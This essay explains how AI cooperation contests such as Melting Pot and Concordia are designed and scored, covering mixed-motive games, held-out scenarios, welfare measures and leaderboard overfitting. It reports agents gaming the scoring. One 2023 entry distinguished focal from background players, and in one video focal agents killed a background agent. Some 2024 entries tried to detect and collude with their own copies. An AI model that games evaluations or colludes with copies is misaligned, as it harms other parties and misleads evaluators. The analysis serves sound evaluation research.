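# Designing AI contests to measure cooperative capabilities

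## What a cooperation contest is

A cooperation contest is a public competition for AI agents, programs that observe a situation and choose actions to reach a goal. Teams of researchers build the agents, and the organisers rank the teams by how well their agents do in simulated situations with partners the agents have never encountered. The situations resemble familiar social problems, such as a polluted river that somebody has to clean or a price that two merchants have to settle. The organisers choose situations in which an agent should do well only by finding arrangements that benefit others too.

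Two contests are central to the subject, and both were part of NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which sponsors research on cooperation among AI systems, ran the Melting Pot Contest with Google DeepMind and MIT between August and November 2023. Entrants trained agents to act in small worlds that look like simple video games. The same partners ran the Concordia Contest in autumn 2024, joined by researchers from UC Berkeley and University College London. Its agents ran on a language model and interacted in ordinary written language. The full report on the Concordia Contest appeared in December 2025.

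### Mixed motives

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020), which set out an agenda for the field, describes a driver who is blocking the cars behind while waiting for a parking space to open up. The driver would happily let those cars pass if none of them would then take the space, but the people in them have no good way to promise that. So everybody waits, although an arrangement exists that would help the people behind without making the waiting driver worse off.

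Researchers call such a situation mixed-motive. The parties' interests partly agree (everyone gains if the traffic moves) and partly conflict (only one car gets the space), so cooperation would benefit them but is hard to achieve. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), the organisers' report on the 2023 event, describes two common forms. In a social dilemma, each party does better by taking more or contributing less, but all of them suffer if everyone does so, as when too many people draw on one shared resource. In a bargaining problem, several agreements would benefit both sides, but the sides prefer different ones and may end up with none.

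AI researchers have often preferred simpler settings. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that purely competitive games are easy to score, because the only question is whether the AI beat its opponent. Games in which all players share a single goal avoid the harder problems of cooperation, since nobody has a reason to deceive a partner or break a promise. According to the same work, most real interactions lie between these extremes, where it is much less obvious what a good score would be. For example, a negotiator who takes as much as possible from a partner does well if judged on its own gain, but badly if judged on how well it cooperated.

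A test of one agent working alone does not measure how well it cooperates. Adding other agents only partly solves this, because the difficulty of the test then depends on those agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) notes that a strategy that works with one fixed set of partners can become useless when the partners change. It gives the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company does not know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival brands or will soon make up most of the traffic, and it needs them to behave well in either case. The number of agents matters as much as who they are. One agent that takes too much from a shared resource may do no harm, while a whole population of such agents empties it.

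Leibo and colleagues also found that agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward often coped worse with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to maximise their own. A high training score, even on a goal that sounds cooperative, was therefore a poor guide to how the agents would behave with new partners.

### One entry, from submission to score

The parts of a contest are easiest to understand by following a single entry. Suppose that a team enters a contest on the 2023 pattern, and that one of the worlds is Clean Up, which the real contest used. Seven players live beside a river and earn reward by picking berries. The river gets dirty over time, and when it is too dirty the berries stop growing. Any player can clean it, but cleaning earns the cleaner nothing directly, and everyone else enjoys the berries that result. (The team, the group sizes and the scores below are invented.)

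The organisers call the world without its players the *substrate*. It consists of the map, the objects and the rules for what happens when a player acts. The team may train its agents in the substrate for as long as it likes, but it cannot practise with the partners its agents will face at the end. Most teams would use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that bring reward.

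Each team then submits the agents that the contest will measure, called *focal agents*. In the 2023 contest, a team submitted a whole population of them for each substrate, and the organisers drew individual players from that population at random. A team therefore could not rely on one dedicated cleaner and six berry-pickers, because a random draw might produce a group with no cleaner. Leibo and colleagues included this rule in the original design to favour generalists, which can work out during play who should do what. In the 2024 contest, each team submitted one agent.

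During a development phase, the team submits early versions, sees how they score on public test situations, and makes changes. For the final test, the organisers add their own agents, the *background population*, to the substrate. For example, one of the bots they built for Clean Up in 2023 cleaned the river only when it saw other players cleaning. A *scenario* is a substrate combined with a background population and a set number of players from each side. A *held-out scenario* is one that entrants cannot see while they build their agents, and doing well in it without any practice is *zero-shot generalisation*.

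Suppose the first held-out scenario places five of the team's agents with two of these conditional cleaners. This is *resident mode*, because focal agents are the majority. If the team's agents regularly take turns cleaning the river, the two bots join in and the berries keep growing. If the team's agents all wait for someone else to start, the bots wait too, and nobody has berries to eat. The second scenario places one focal agent among six bots. This is *visitor mode*, which, according to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), the expanded version of the suite the contest drew on, often tests whether a newcomer can observe and follow the majority's conventions. Here the newcomer does best by going to the river first, because the bots will follow. An agent trained only with dependable cleaners might never learn this.

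Leibo and colleagues also described *universalisation*, a mode in which copies of one focal agent fill every place. It corresponds to asking how you would like it if everyone behaved as you do. They included it mainly to diagnose failures, because it involves no strangers and a team could practise for it.

To score an entry, the organisers average the focal agents' reward in each scenario and leave out what the bots earned. If five residents collect 40 berries each in one scenario and a lone visitor collects 10 in another, the entry scores 25 when the two scenarios have equal weight. A team that does well with its own agents but badly with strangers therefore ranks in the middle. In 2023 the organisers also rescaled the results so that a score above 1.0 meant the entry had beaten the best baseline agent.

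The 2023 contest ended at this point. The 2024 contest added *cross-play*, in which the top-ranked entries interacted with one another. Having learned the habits of the organisers' bots helps an agent little here, because rival teams wrote its partners. The idea goes back to tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran among strategies submitted by other researchers.

Contests for language model agents use the same terms, though some parts work differently. A substrate in the Concordia Contest was a situation described in prose, such as a strike vote or an alliance between two villages, and a program called the Game Master determined what followed from each agent's stated intentions. Entrants wrote a *scaffold*, the code around a language model that gives it memory, prompts, calculations and rules, but did not train the model itself.

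### What the contests set out to measure

The organisers want to measure what they call cooperative intelligence, and they modelled its definition on an older definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions of human intelligence from psychologists and other experts, looked for what they had in common, and summarised it in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their framework has an agent, an environment and a goal, which is expressed as a reward signal that the environment sends to the agent. They chose a reward signal because a machine, like an animal being trained with food, may not understand instructions.

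This definition treats intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has, so it does not list specific ones such as reasoning or memory. It also gives great weight to breadth, since an agent that excels in one environment and fails elsewhere scores poorly. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts it among the definitions closest to a consensus among researchers. The mathematical version adds up an agent's expected reward over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) observes that nobody can apply this version directly to a real agent. Anyone who wants a usable test has to pick a limited set of environments and defend the choice.

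In 2011, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argued that a realistic measure should give more weight to environments that contain other agents with social abilities. Hernández-Orallo later sat on the advisory boards of both contests, and Trivedi and colleagues cite the argument as part of their reason for using Melting Pot.

The organisers' working definition of cooperative intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare", across many environments and with many different partners. It goes further than the previous definition by requiring an agent to generalise across partners as well as environments, and to promote social welfare as well as achieve its goals. For the 2023 contest, Trivedi and colleagues measured social welfare as the sum of all players' rewards. They said they chose this measure for simplicity and did not claim it was the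 best way to add up people's interests.

The definition covers ability but not motive, so an agent that cooperates only because it benefits from doing so can still score highly. It also describes a single agent, whereas Dafoe and colleagues had used the term *social intelligence* for a group's ability to solve its problems together. The definition includes everyone's welfare, but the score in the example above counts only the berries of the focal agents.

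The organisers try to close that gap through their choice of scenarios. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025), the report on the 2024 contest, calls a setting *cooperation-eliciting* when a focal agent does well in it if and only if it takes the opportunities for mutual gain. In such a setting, an agent's own reward can serve as a measure of its cooperativeness. Much of the value of a contest's results depends on whether its scenarios have this property, which is difficult to determine.

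### Why hold a contest

Melting Pot had been a benchmark since 2021, before anyone ran a contest on it. A benchmark is a standing set of tests that any researcher can run at any time, and Melting Pot offered more than 80 scenarios. Joel Leibo of DeepMind, first author of the paper that introduced it, also helped to organise both contests. A contest adds many people who had no part in writing the scoring rule and want to win under it. If there is a way to get a high score without cooperating, one of them will probably find it.

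This happened in 2023. The organisers had assumed that agents that learned by trial and error would not exploit the difference between focal and background players, and they had not accounted for teams that wrote their agents' behaviour by hand. The top-ranked entry was hand-written and included code to tell the two kinds of player apart. In a video of one submission, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared its territory. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have used several measures of social welfare. They might well have learned this without a contest, but they had not done so in the two years the benchmark had been public.

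Smith and colleagues describe their contest as an "elicitation mechanism", meaning that the designers use its rules to tell entrants what kind of agent they are looking for. The risk is that entrants respond to the rules as written, which may not capture what the designers want. A contest result therefore depends on the rules as well as the agents, and it can be hard to tell which caused a disappointing outcome.

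The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023*, the official page for entrants, lists the contest's aims as progress in the field, consensus on how to measure cooperation, and the involvement of more researchers. Seeking consensus comes closest to testing the scoring rule, which was not the organisers' main purpose. The contest report adds a more cautious aim, which the organisers call differential progress. Some skills that help agents cooperate also help them coerce. For example, an agent that can credibly commit to a peace agreement can also credibly commit to a threat. The organisers hoped to encourage skills that are more useful for cooperation than for anything else, as far as such skills can be separated out.

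The organizers of the 2023 *Melting Pot Contest* at NeurIPS thought earlier contests had covered only parts of the problem, such as negotiation or teamwork with unfamiliar teammates. Their proposal promised mixed-motive games, partners the agents had not met, several environments instead of one, and groups of more than seven players.

Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, a retrospective from March 2025, states that the contest's primary goal was to build a community of researchers interested in cooperation among language models. The secondary goal was to collect agents for a technical report and learn which designs lead to more cooperation. Much of the arrangement fits the primary goal. The announcement page, Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024*, offered $10,000 in prizes, $10,000 in travel grants and up to $50,000 in computing credits for people from under-resourced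 groups, and it invited the best performers to co-author the report. The Foundation also ran a weekend hackathon with Apart Research in September 2024, which gave newcomers a way to get involved, according to CBMM's *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024*, an announcement from a research centre at MIT.

By that standard the contests did well, with more than 600 people taking part in 2023 and 197 in 2024. But high turnout doesn't show that the scores measured cooperation, and the goals of attracting entrants and measuring cooperation can conflict. Smith and colleagues ran every 2024 entry on the same small language model, partly to keep the contest affordable and open to teams without much money. The results therefore reflect only the level of cooperation that model could manage.

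## What a contest should reward

Smith and colleagues want a contest to reward agents that adapt well to new situations and new partners. To define adapting well to partners, they borrow from evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to study which behaviours persist in a population. A standard question in that field is whether a population that behaves in one way can hold its own when a few members start behaving differently. Smith and colleagues ask this about cooperation. They look for agents whose ways of cooperating have three properties:

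- They hold up against strategies that do not cooperate.
- They stay the same wherever that is possible.
- They change only when a better way of cooperating is on offer.

The strangers in a scenario determine which property it tests. In resident mode, several copies of a focal agent, for example four, share a world with one stranger. The scenario tests whether cooperation stays stable if the stranger cooperates, and whether the focal agents can resist exploitation if the stranger exploits others. In visitor mode, a single focal agent joins a group of strangers, for example four. If they already cooperate in their own way, the scenario tests whether the newcomer notices and adapts. Smith and colleagues attach no property to the remaining case, a lone visitor among strangers who do not cooperate. Often the best the visitor can do there is avoid being exploited.

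Visitor mode only loosely tests whether an agent changes for the better, because it measures whether the newcomer conforms. If four strangers all stop picking berries on the same day to clean the river, a newcomer used to a more efficient rota does well by adopting their habit, even though its own is better. One defence of the test is that a single agent can rarely change the habits of four others, so following them secures the most mutual gain available.

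Resident mode has a different weakness. Most of a focal agent's partners there are copies of itself, so an agent that recognises its copies can cooperate with them and nobody else. At least two teams in 2024 worked on this. Secret AIgent tried to detect its clones to encourage cooperation among them, and Sherlock looked for likely colluders and switched strategy depending on whether it found any. They ranked only 20th and 23rd on a list of 26. Visitor mode guards against this strategy because a visitor has no copies to find.

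The original Melting Pot paper, by Leibo and colleagues, required agents to do well across a range of situations in which they depend on one another, to cope with individuals they have not met, and to pass the universalisation test. None of these requirements mentions cooperation directly. The 2021 suite also included purely competitive games, so the requirements had to suit capture the flag as well as a game about sharing a river.

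### Counting cooperators

Smith and colleagues describe a substrate as a partially observable stochastic game without rewards, written E = ⟨S, O, A, p⟩. In a world of haggling merchants, S would contain every possible state of that world, including how much money each merchant has. O contains what each merchant can observe, and A what each can do. The game is stochastic because the function p takes the current state and everyone's actions and gives the probabilities of what happens next and what each merchant then sees. It is partially observable because no merchant sees everything. An agent's strategy, or policy, turns the history of what it has seen and done into probabilities for its next action.

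Such games normally also include a function that gives each player a reward. Melting Pot substrates have one, so a researcher can work out from the berry rewards in Clean Up that cleaning benefits the other players. Smith and colleagues leave rewards out of the formal substrate, which then describes only what can happen, so somebody has to decide which behaviour counts as cooperative.

The organisers, Smith and colleagues, divide the players' strategies into a cooperative set and a non-cooperative set. They follow the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1973 simplified group problems by giving each person only two options, such as wearing a hockey helmet or not. They then write background strategies based on familiar human types, including the naive altruist, the stubborn player and the person who cooperates if others do.

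A scenario G consists of a substrate E, a background strategy ρ and a mode (resident or visitor). The score s(G, π) of a focal strategy π is the share of all agents in the scenario that play jointly cooperative strategies. This share includes the background agents, so a visitor among four unconditional cooperators scores at least 0.8 whatever it does. The score is more informative about the visitor when the background agents react to it, because one refusal may then lead several of them to stop cooperating.

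The division into two sets comes from earlier work with explicit cut-offs. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied a game in which two players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other player. They measured aggressiveness by how often a player fired, and counted players below one threshold as cooperators, players above a higher threshold as defectors, and those in between as neither. They pointed out that cooperativeness is usually a matter of degree, so researchers have to choose where to draw the lines. Smith and colleagues describe a partition, which strictly speaking leaves no middle ground, so organisers must put a worker who strikes on three days out of five on one side or the other.

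### Averaging returns

Melting Pot measures success by reward. For a scenario with m focal players, the *focal per-capita return* is

R̄ = (1/m) × (the sum of the expected total rewards of the m focal players).

The background players affect this average only through what they do.

Trivedi and colleagues turned this into a measure of cooperative intelligence by averaging over scenarios:

CI(F) = ∫ R̄(F(M) | S) dP(S).

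Here F is the entrant's method for producing agents, F(M) is the population it produces for the substrate M, S is a scenario, and P is a probability distribution that weights the scenarios. The contest replaced the integral with an ordinary average of normalised scores over the held-out scenarios.

Trivedi and colleagues used social welfare, the sum of all players' rewards, to determine which behaviour counts as cooperative, but the formula for CI does not include that sum. Welfare affects the result only through the choice of scenarios, so that choice has to be right. Their stated condition was that an agent *can* achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. The Concordia report has a stricter condition, that the agent does well if, *and only if*, it takes the opportunities for mutual gain. A scenario can satisfy the first condition and still give the highest score to an agent that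 contributes nothing.

### Five players and a shared project

Suppose five villagers can each join in repairing a well. Joining costs 2. If at least three join, the repair succeeds and all five receive 5, whether or not they joined. The focal agent is a visitor, and its four co-players always join. It earns 5 − 2 = 3 if it joins and 5 if it stays out, because the repair succeeds either way. An agent that does nothing gets the best possible return, so the scenario is not cooperation-eliciting.

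Now suppose the repair needs all five villagers. The visitor earns 3 if it joins and 0 if it stays out, because the repair then fails. Its own return now rewards the behaviour the organisers are looking for.

If one of the four co-players is replaced by someone who never joins, and the repair still requires five players, it cannot succeed. The visitor would lose 2 by joining and nothing by staying out, so joining, which was the best choice with the original co-players, is now a mistake.

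| Scenario | Visitor joins | Visitor stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Needs three; four others join | Earns 3; group total 15; 5 of 5 join | Earns 5; group total 17; 4 of 5 join |
| Needs five; four others join | Earns 3; group total 15; 5 of 5 join | Earns 0; group total −8; 4 of 5 join |
| Needs five; three others join, one never does | Earns −2; group total −8; 4 of 5 join | Earns 0; group total −6; 3 of 5 join |

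In general, the visitor gains by joining only when the number of other joiners is exactly one short of what the repair needs. With more joiners, the repair succeeds without the visitor, and with fewer, it fails even with the visitor's help. If the repair needed four people, the visitor would again do best by joining, despite the villager who always refuses. Whether a situation is cooperation-eliciting therefore depends on both the payoffs and the co-players, so organisers have to set both. They also have to give the agent some way to find out what the others will do, such as a conversation or earlier rounds, because otherwise even an excellent agent can only guess.

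Researchers can use a *Schelling diagram* to check whether a scenario is a social dilemma. The diagram plots what an agent earns by cooperating and by defecting for each possible number of other cooperators. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses it to define a social dilemma for any number of players. Agents must earn more when all cooperate than when all defect, and more than an agent earns by cooperating while others exploit it. They must also face at least one of two temptations to defect: *fear*, where defecting earns more when few others cooperate, or *greed*, where defecting earns more when most others cooperate.

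A repair that needs three people involves both fear and greed. A villager who joins alone loses 2, and one who stays out while the rest join ends up 2 better off than by joining. When the repair needs all five, only fear remains. A visitor among four reliable cooperators has no reason to fear joining, so in a single round its own payoff favors cooperating only if there is no greed.

Removing greed in this way makes the problem more fragile, because a repair that needs everybody fails if anyone refuses. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) notes that a dilemma generally takes more coordination to solve when it needs a larger minimum number of cooperators.

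Repeating the game is another option. Suppose the repair needs three people, there are ten rounds, and the four co-players join until somebody stays out and then never join again. A visitor that joins every time earns 30. One that stays out from the start earns 5 in the first round and nothing after that. But a visitor that joins nine times and stays out in the last round earns 32, so the best strategy still includes one act of free-riding. In the appendix to their report, Smith and colleagues write that agents in their environments had short-term reasons to defect, but that doing so "typically" lowered both social welfare and the defector's own performance. That wording allows for exceptions like the last round, and contestants have a reason to look for them.

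Organisers can also test their environments directly. Hughes and colleagues studied video-game worlds whose cooperating and defecting strategies nobody could work out by hand, so they trained agents to produce them. In Cleanup, a forerunner of Clean Up, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward for cleaning. The resulting diagrams confirmed that both of their worlds were social dilemmas. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) ran the same kind of test with a language model, GPT-6-Luna, giving each agent a cooperative or a self-interested role and keeping the rest of the prompt identical. In one environment, OpenHarvest, defecting gave an agent a higher return however many of its four co-players cooperated. In an environment like that, an agent's own return could measure cooperation only if its partners responded to defection.

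### Two ways to score the same contest

Smith and colleagues define the score as the share of agents that play jointly cooperative strategies. The report's appendix, however, describes a final ranking based on average returns across scenarios. A reward model built on a language model scored each agent on its own outcomes. Smith and colleagues justify using returns as a proxy for cooperation by saying that the environments required agents to cooperate skilfully to do well individually. The Cooperative AI Foundation had told entrants before the contest that it would rank them on average returns. Smith and colleagues call the share-based measure an ideal standard that practical limits kept the contest from fully meeting, but they do not discuss what the switch to returns might change.

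The switch does little harm in cooperation-eliciting scenarios. When the repair needs all five people and the other four join, joining raises both the visitor's return and the share of cooperators. The measures disagree in the other two scenarios in the table. When the repair needs only three people, joining raises the share but lowers the return. When one villager always refuses and the repair cannot succeed, the return is the better measure, because it rewards the visitor for recognising this, while the share rewards it for contributing anyway.

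Smith and colleagues do not define "jointly", and much depends on its meaning. If strategies count only when they succeed together, the hopeless repair scores zero whatever the visitor does. This removes the reward for wasted effort, but it also gives no credit for recognizing the partner who refuses. The definition has some practical importance because the 2024 test included a few scenarios with uncooperative partners.

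### Who picks the scenarios

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence had a rule for weighting environments, although nobody could compute the result. A contest has no such rule, so the distribution P reflects what the organisers consider worth testing. Trivedi and colleagues say their distribution covers scenarios judged in advance to be interesting for research on cooperation.

The weight a contest gives each scenario can decide which agent wins. If the three scenarios in the table count equally, an agent that always joins earns 3, 3 and −2, for an average of 1.33. An agent that never joins earns 5, 0 and 0, for an average of 1.67, and wins. If the contest adds a second copy of the scenario in which the repair needs all five and the other four join, the first agent's average rises to 1.75 and the second's falls to 1.25, so the first wins. An agent that can tell when its help is decisive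 would beat both in either version, with returns of 5, 3 and 0, but it would also free-ride whenever it could.

Normalisation also affects how much each scenario counts. *Beyond the high score* (2025), a re-analysis of the contest, explains that the 2023 rescaling used both the worst and the best baseline agents, so a score below zero meant that an entry had done worse than the worst baseline. Where the baselines earned similar rewards, a small gain in reward could change the score a lot. Smith and colleagues instead used each scenario's theoretical minimum and maximum in their analysis of the 2024 results. This makes the scale independent of the baselines, but the theoretical maximum may be far higher than any agent could reach with the partners it was given.

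Trivedi and colleagues say they looked for environments that were diverse, solvable and likely to require different kinds of cooperation, so the organisers' choices were not arbitrary. Still, a high score means that an agent did well on the problems these researchers chose, in the proportions they chose.

### Whose gains count

In 2021, Leibo and colleagues suggested supplementing the per-capita return with the background players' average return and a measure of how equally those players shared it. They argued that harm to the background players might indicate how the agents would affect people. The 2023 ranking used neither measure, and some entrants did well at the background players' expense.

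*Melting Pot 2.0* explains that the main measure is not simply everyone's total reward because, in a zero-sum game, that total is zero however the agents behave. This is a good reason for a suite that includes such games, but it applies less to the contest, which used only mixed-motive substrates.

Using the total would not have settled the matter, though. In the version of the well that needs three people, the group's total is higher when the visitor stays out (17 against 15), because a fifth contributor gives up 2 and adds nothing. Trivedi and colleagues mention two other possible measures of welfare. *Nash welfare*, the product of the players' returns, is also higher when the visitor stays out (405 against 243). *Rawlsian welfare*, the return of the worst-off player, is 3 in both cases. The objection to the free rider is that four people contributed and it did not, which only a measure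 of fairness or equality would capture.

The 2017 definition of a two-player social dilemma deals with this problem by also requiring that players do better when both cooperate than when each has an equal chance of exploiting and being exploited. The definition that Hughes and colleagues give for larger groups has no equivalent requirement, so the well that needs three people qualifies as a social dilemma even though the group does best when exactly three people join, for a total of 19.

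Contest designers also have to decide who belongs to the group. In Labor Collective Action, one of the 2024 substrates, workers decide each day whether to strike. According to Smith and colleagues, a strike with enough support wins higher wages, "benefiting all". That can hardly include the boss, who is also a character in the scenario and pays those wages. If striking is the cooperative strategy, the designers have decided that cooperation among the workers is what matters and the boss's loss does not count against it. Many people would agree, but others would see a conflict between two sides.

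### Labels in place of sums

Smith and colleagues argue that deciding in advance which strategies are cooperative lets them "sidestep" well-known problems with comparing people's welfare. The main problem is that adding up gains requires a common unit. If a deal gives one merchant two coins more and another one coin less, the total rises by one coin, but that is an improvement only if a coin matters equally to both. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether such comparisons make sense. A contest that counts cooperators avoids this problem because it doesn't add one agent's gains to another's.

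The argument works when cooperation makes every party better off. If all five villagers are needed and each ends up with 3 instead of 0, we can see that joining is better without comparing one villager's gain with another's. The definition of cooperation-eliciting is meant for this case, since it refers to *mutual* gains.

Many situations in a contest are more complicated. If a seller paid 1 for some fruit and a buyer values it at 5, both gain from any price in between, but their interests conflict over which price they agree on. A label that counts reaching a deal as cooperative applies equally to a price of 1.10 and a price of 4.90. A score based on returns distinguishes between these prices, but it rewards whichever merchant pushes the price further in its own favour.

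Unequal costs cause a more serious difficulty. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* notes that the standard formal definitions of a social dilemma apply to symmetrical games, in which players are interchangeable. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) studies dilemmas in which the players' payoffs differ, and still divides strategies into cooperative and defecting ones. Suppose the well needs all five villagers, but joining costs one of them 6 because he lives far away. If everybody joins, he loses 1, the other four gain 3 each, and the group gains 11. Labelling his joining as cooperative implies that the others' gains justify his loss. The organisers would be making that comparison of welfare in a label, where entrants and readers are less likely to notice it than in a formula.

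As a safeguard, organisers could call a strategy cooperative only if every player does better under it than without cooperation. That rule would exclude the case of the distant villager, unless the others compensated him for the journey. It would also exclude the strike if the boss counts as a player.

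## Hidden test scenarios and what entrants are told

Under any scoring measure, a team can raise its score by building an agent that cooperates better or one that merely suits the particular situations in the test. Organisers hide part of the test to make the second approach less useful.

A program that has memorised the labels of a thousand photographs will label those photographs perfectly but may still mislabel new ones. Machine-learning researchers call this *overfitting* and guard against it by training a program on one part of their data and testing it on another. Smith and colleagues describe the two phases of the Concordia Contest, one with public scenarios and one with hidden ones, as equivalent to this split. The hidden phase was meant to stop teams from designing agents around quirks of the substrates or the background players.

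The analogy with machine-learning test sets is limited, because most of those sets have thousands of examples from the same source as the training examples. The Concordia Contest had 14 held-out scenarios, which the organisers deliberately made different from the public ones. If an agent's score falls between the phases, the agent may have overfitted, or the hidden scenarios may have been harder. Organisers could distinguish these explanations by also holding back some scenarios of the same kind as the public ones.

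### What organisers can vary

Organisers can change a scenario's setting, the number of players, the partners or the rules. Moving a haggling scene to another town changes the words but not the payoffs, so it tests whether an agent depends on surface details. Changing the number of players can change which action is best. If repairing a well takes five people, everybody in a village of five has to join in, but three people in a village of eight can stay at home. New partners can also change the best action, even when the rules stay the same. New rules are the hardest change, because the agent has to work out what counts as cooperation.

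Smith and colleagues built the scenarios in both phases from the same five substrates, varying the place, the time, the number of players and the partners. CBMM's announcement had promised a test on new social situations, but these were new versions of five familiar kinds of situation, so a team could have written a separate routine for each kind. The hidden scenarios therefore tested how well agents coped with new partners and settings more than with new rules.

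### The veil of ignorance

Smith and colleagues think that announcing the scoring method is a way to get the agents they want. They argue that entrants know an agent does well only if it finds opportunities for mutual gain. But entrants don't know where their agent will be or whom it will meet, so they cannot write down the right action in advance. Smith and colleagues conclude that the best entry is one that works out during play what counts as cooperating, and then does it.

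They call this arrangement a "veil of ignorance", a phrase from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know what position they would hold in society. Because they could end up in any position, they would have a selfish reason to care about everyone. In the contest, however, entrants know that only their own agent's rewards will count. The veil gives them a reason to prepare for many situations, but no reason to care how the background players fare. Resident mode is a little closer to Rawls, since an agent that exploits others there mostly exploits its own copies.

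The organisers also use the phrase in another sense. Each agent plays a character with its own memories, personality and social position, which the team doesn't know in advance. The same scaffold may have to play a village elder in one scenario and a fruit seller in another, so it has to work for any character.

| | What entrants knew | What the organisers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | The five substrates, with public scenarios for practice | The places, times and group sizes of the final scenarios |
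| Partners | That some would be familiar and others unfamiliar | The final background players, and which rival agents they would meet |
| Scoring | Average returns across scenarios, in self-play and cross-play | The full ranking, until the contest ended |

The Cooperative AI Foundation published a list of the skills it would test, such as promise-keeping, negotiation, reciprocity, compromise and sanctioning. It planned to end the development phase on 31 October 2024, but according to Smith and colleagues, the phase ran until 15 November, which gave teams about two more weeks of feedback.

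The argument for hiding the test scenarios assumes that they reward cooperation and vary enough for a general strategy to beat a collection of specialized ones. With five known substrates, the contest may not have met the second condition.

### A guarantee with exceptions

Smith and colleagues want scenarios to have a cooperation-eliciting substrate and a *cooperation-oriented* background population, meaning that the partners offer an opportunity to cooperate. They write that they guaranteed both properties in both phases, but when they later explain the guarantee, they write that "most combinations" had these properties. The organisers included uncooperative partners in some of the final scenarios to see whether agents could adapt.

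This difference could have mattered to entrants. With the well that needs all five villagers, an agent that always joins gains when its four partners are reliable and loses when one of them never joins. The development phase contained only cooperation-oriented partners, so a team that relied on the guarantee would have seen this agent do well every time and had no reason to protect it against partners who refuse.

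Payoffs alone do not make a scenario cooperation-eliciting, so an exception for the partners also weakens the claim about the scenarios. This is true even if the guarantee holds for the substrates, all five of which Smith and colleagues describe as cooperation-eliciting.

The organisers had a good reason to include uncooperative partners. They wanted agents that could keep cooperating even when others tried to exploit them, which they couldn't test with cooperative partners alone. Entrants also had some warning, because the Foundation's list of skills included sanctioning, which has little use if everyone cooperates. Smith and colleagues add that they asked for agents that cooperate while keeping "irrational losses" small.

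Even so, the exception makes the results harder to interpret. Several participants reported that their agents scored much higher in development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible cause. Uncooperative partners are another, because even an ideal agent earns less when nobody will work with it. The organisers could have avoided this confusion by telling entrants that some partners might refuse to cooperate and including one such partner in the public scenarios, while keeping secret which final scenarios contained them.

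### How feedback gives the test away

A hidden test stays hidden only as long as entrants learn nothing from it, and every score that organisers report reveals a little.

The simplest problem is selection. Suppose a team makes three equally good submissions, and each score equals the agent's true ability plus an independent, normally distributed error. On average, the highest of the three scores will be about 0.85 standard deviations too high (exactly 3/(2√π)). If the true score is 0.50 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.04, the highest score will average about 0.534. The inflation grows to about 1.5 standard deviations with ten submissions and about 2.2 with fifty.

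AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* allowed up to three submissions in the test phase and counted the highest score. If every team submits three times and the errors in their scores are of similar size, counting the highest inflates each team's score by about the same amount, and the ranking changes little. But a team that submits only once is at a disadvantage, and a team with an erratic agent gains more than one with a steady agent.

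Organisers can remove part of the inflation in the chosen entry's score by running the entry again and reporting only the new score. Rerunning the same scenarios removes the luck of the first run, but only new scenarios can reveal whether the agent happens to suit those it was tested on.

A more serious problem arises when teams use each score to decide what to try next. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives an example using a quiz with 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers. An entrant who knows nothing submits many random answer sheets, keeps those that get more than half right, and combines them by taking the majority answer to each question. Each kept sheet agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages, so the combined sheet scores well above half on the leaderboard. In the paper's simulation, it still scored close to half on 8,000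 other questions that had no effect on the leaderboard.

Few teams would attack a contest in this way, but an honest team can do something similar by accident if it repeatedly changes a prompt and keeps the changes that raise the score. Some of these changes make the agent more cooperative, while others only fit it to the public partners, and the team can't tell which from the score alone.

### Submission limits and the Ladder

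The usual remedy is to limit how often teams may submit. The Concordia organisers allowed one development submission every 24 hours, and AIcrowd allowed two a day. Both sets of rules also prohibited entering the same work more than once, because a team with several accounts could otherwise multiply its allowance. During the test phase of the Melting Pot Contest, entrants received only scores and error reports, and the organisers kept the leaderboard hidden until the conference.

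Limits have a cost. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, point out that they also restrict honest teams' ability to improve their entries. Blum and Hardt proposed a different solution, which limits what a team learns from a submission instead of how often it submits. Their leaderboard, the Ladder, works as follows:

1. The organisers choose a margin, η.
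2. When a team submits, they compare the new score with the team's best score on the leaderboard.
3. If the new score is higher by more than η, they publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise they show the old best score again.

Suppose the margin is 0.05 and a team's best score is 0.60. If its next submission scores 0.63, the leaderboard still shows 0.60, and the team learns only that it has not made a large improvement. If a later submission scores 0.67, the leaderboard shows 0.65. With this margin, a team can receive only about twenty such updates on a scale from 0 to 1, however many times it submits.

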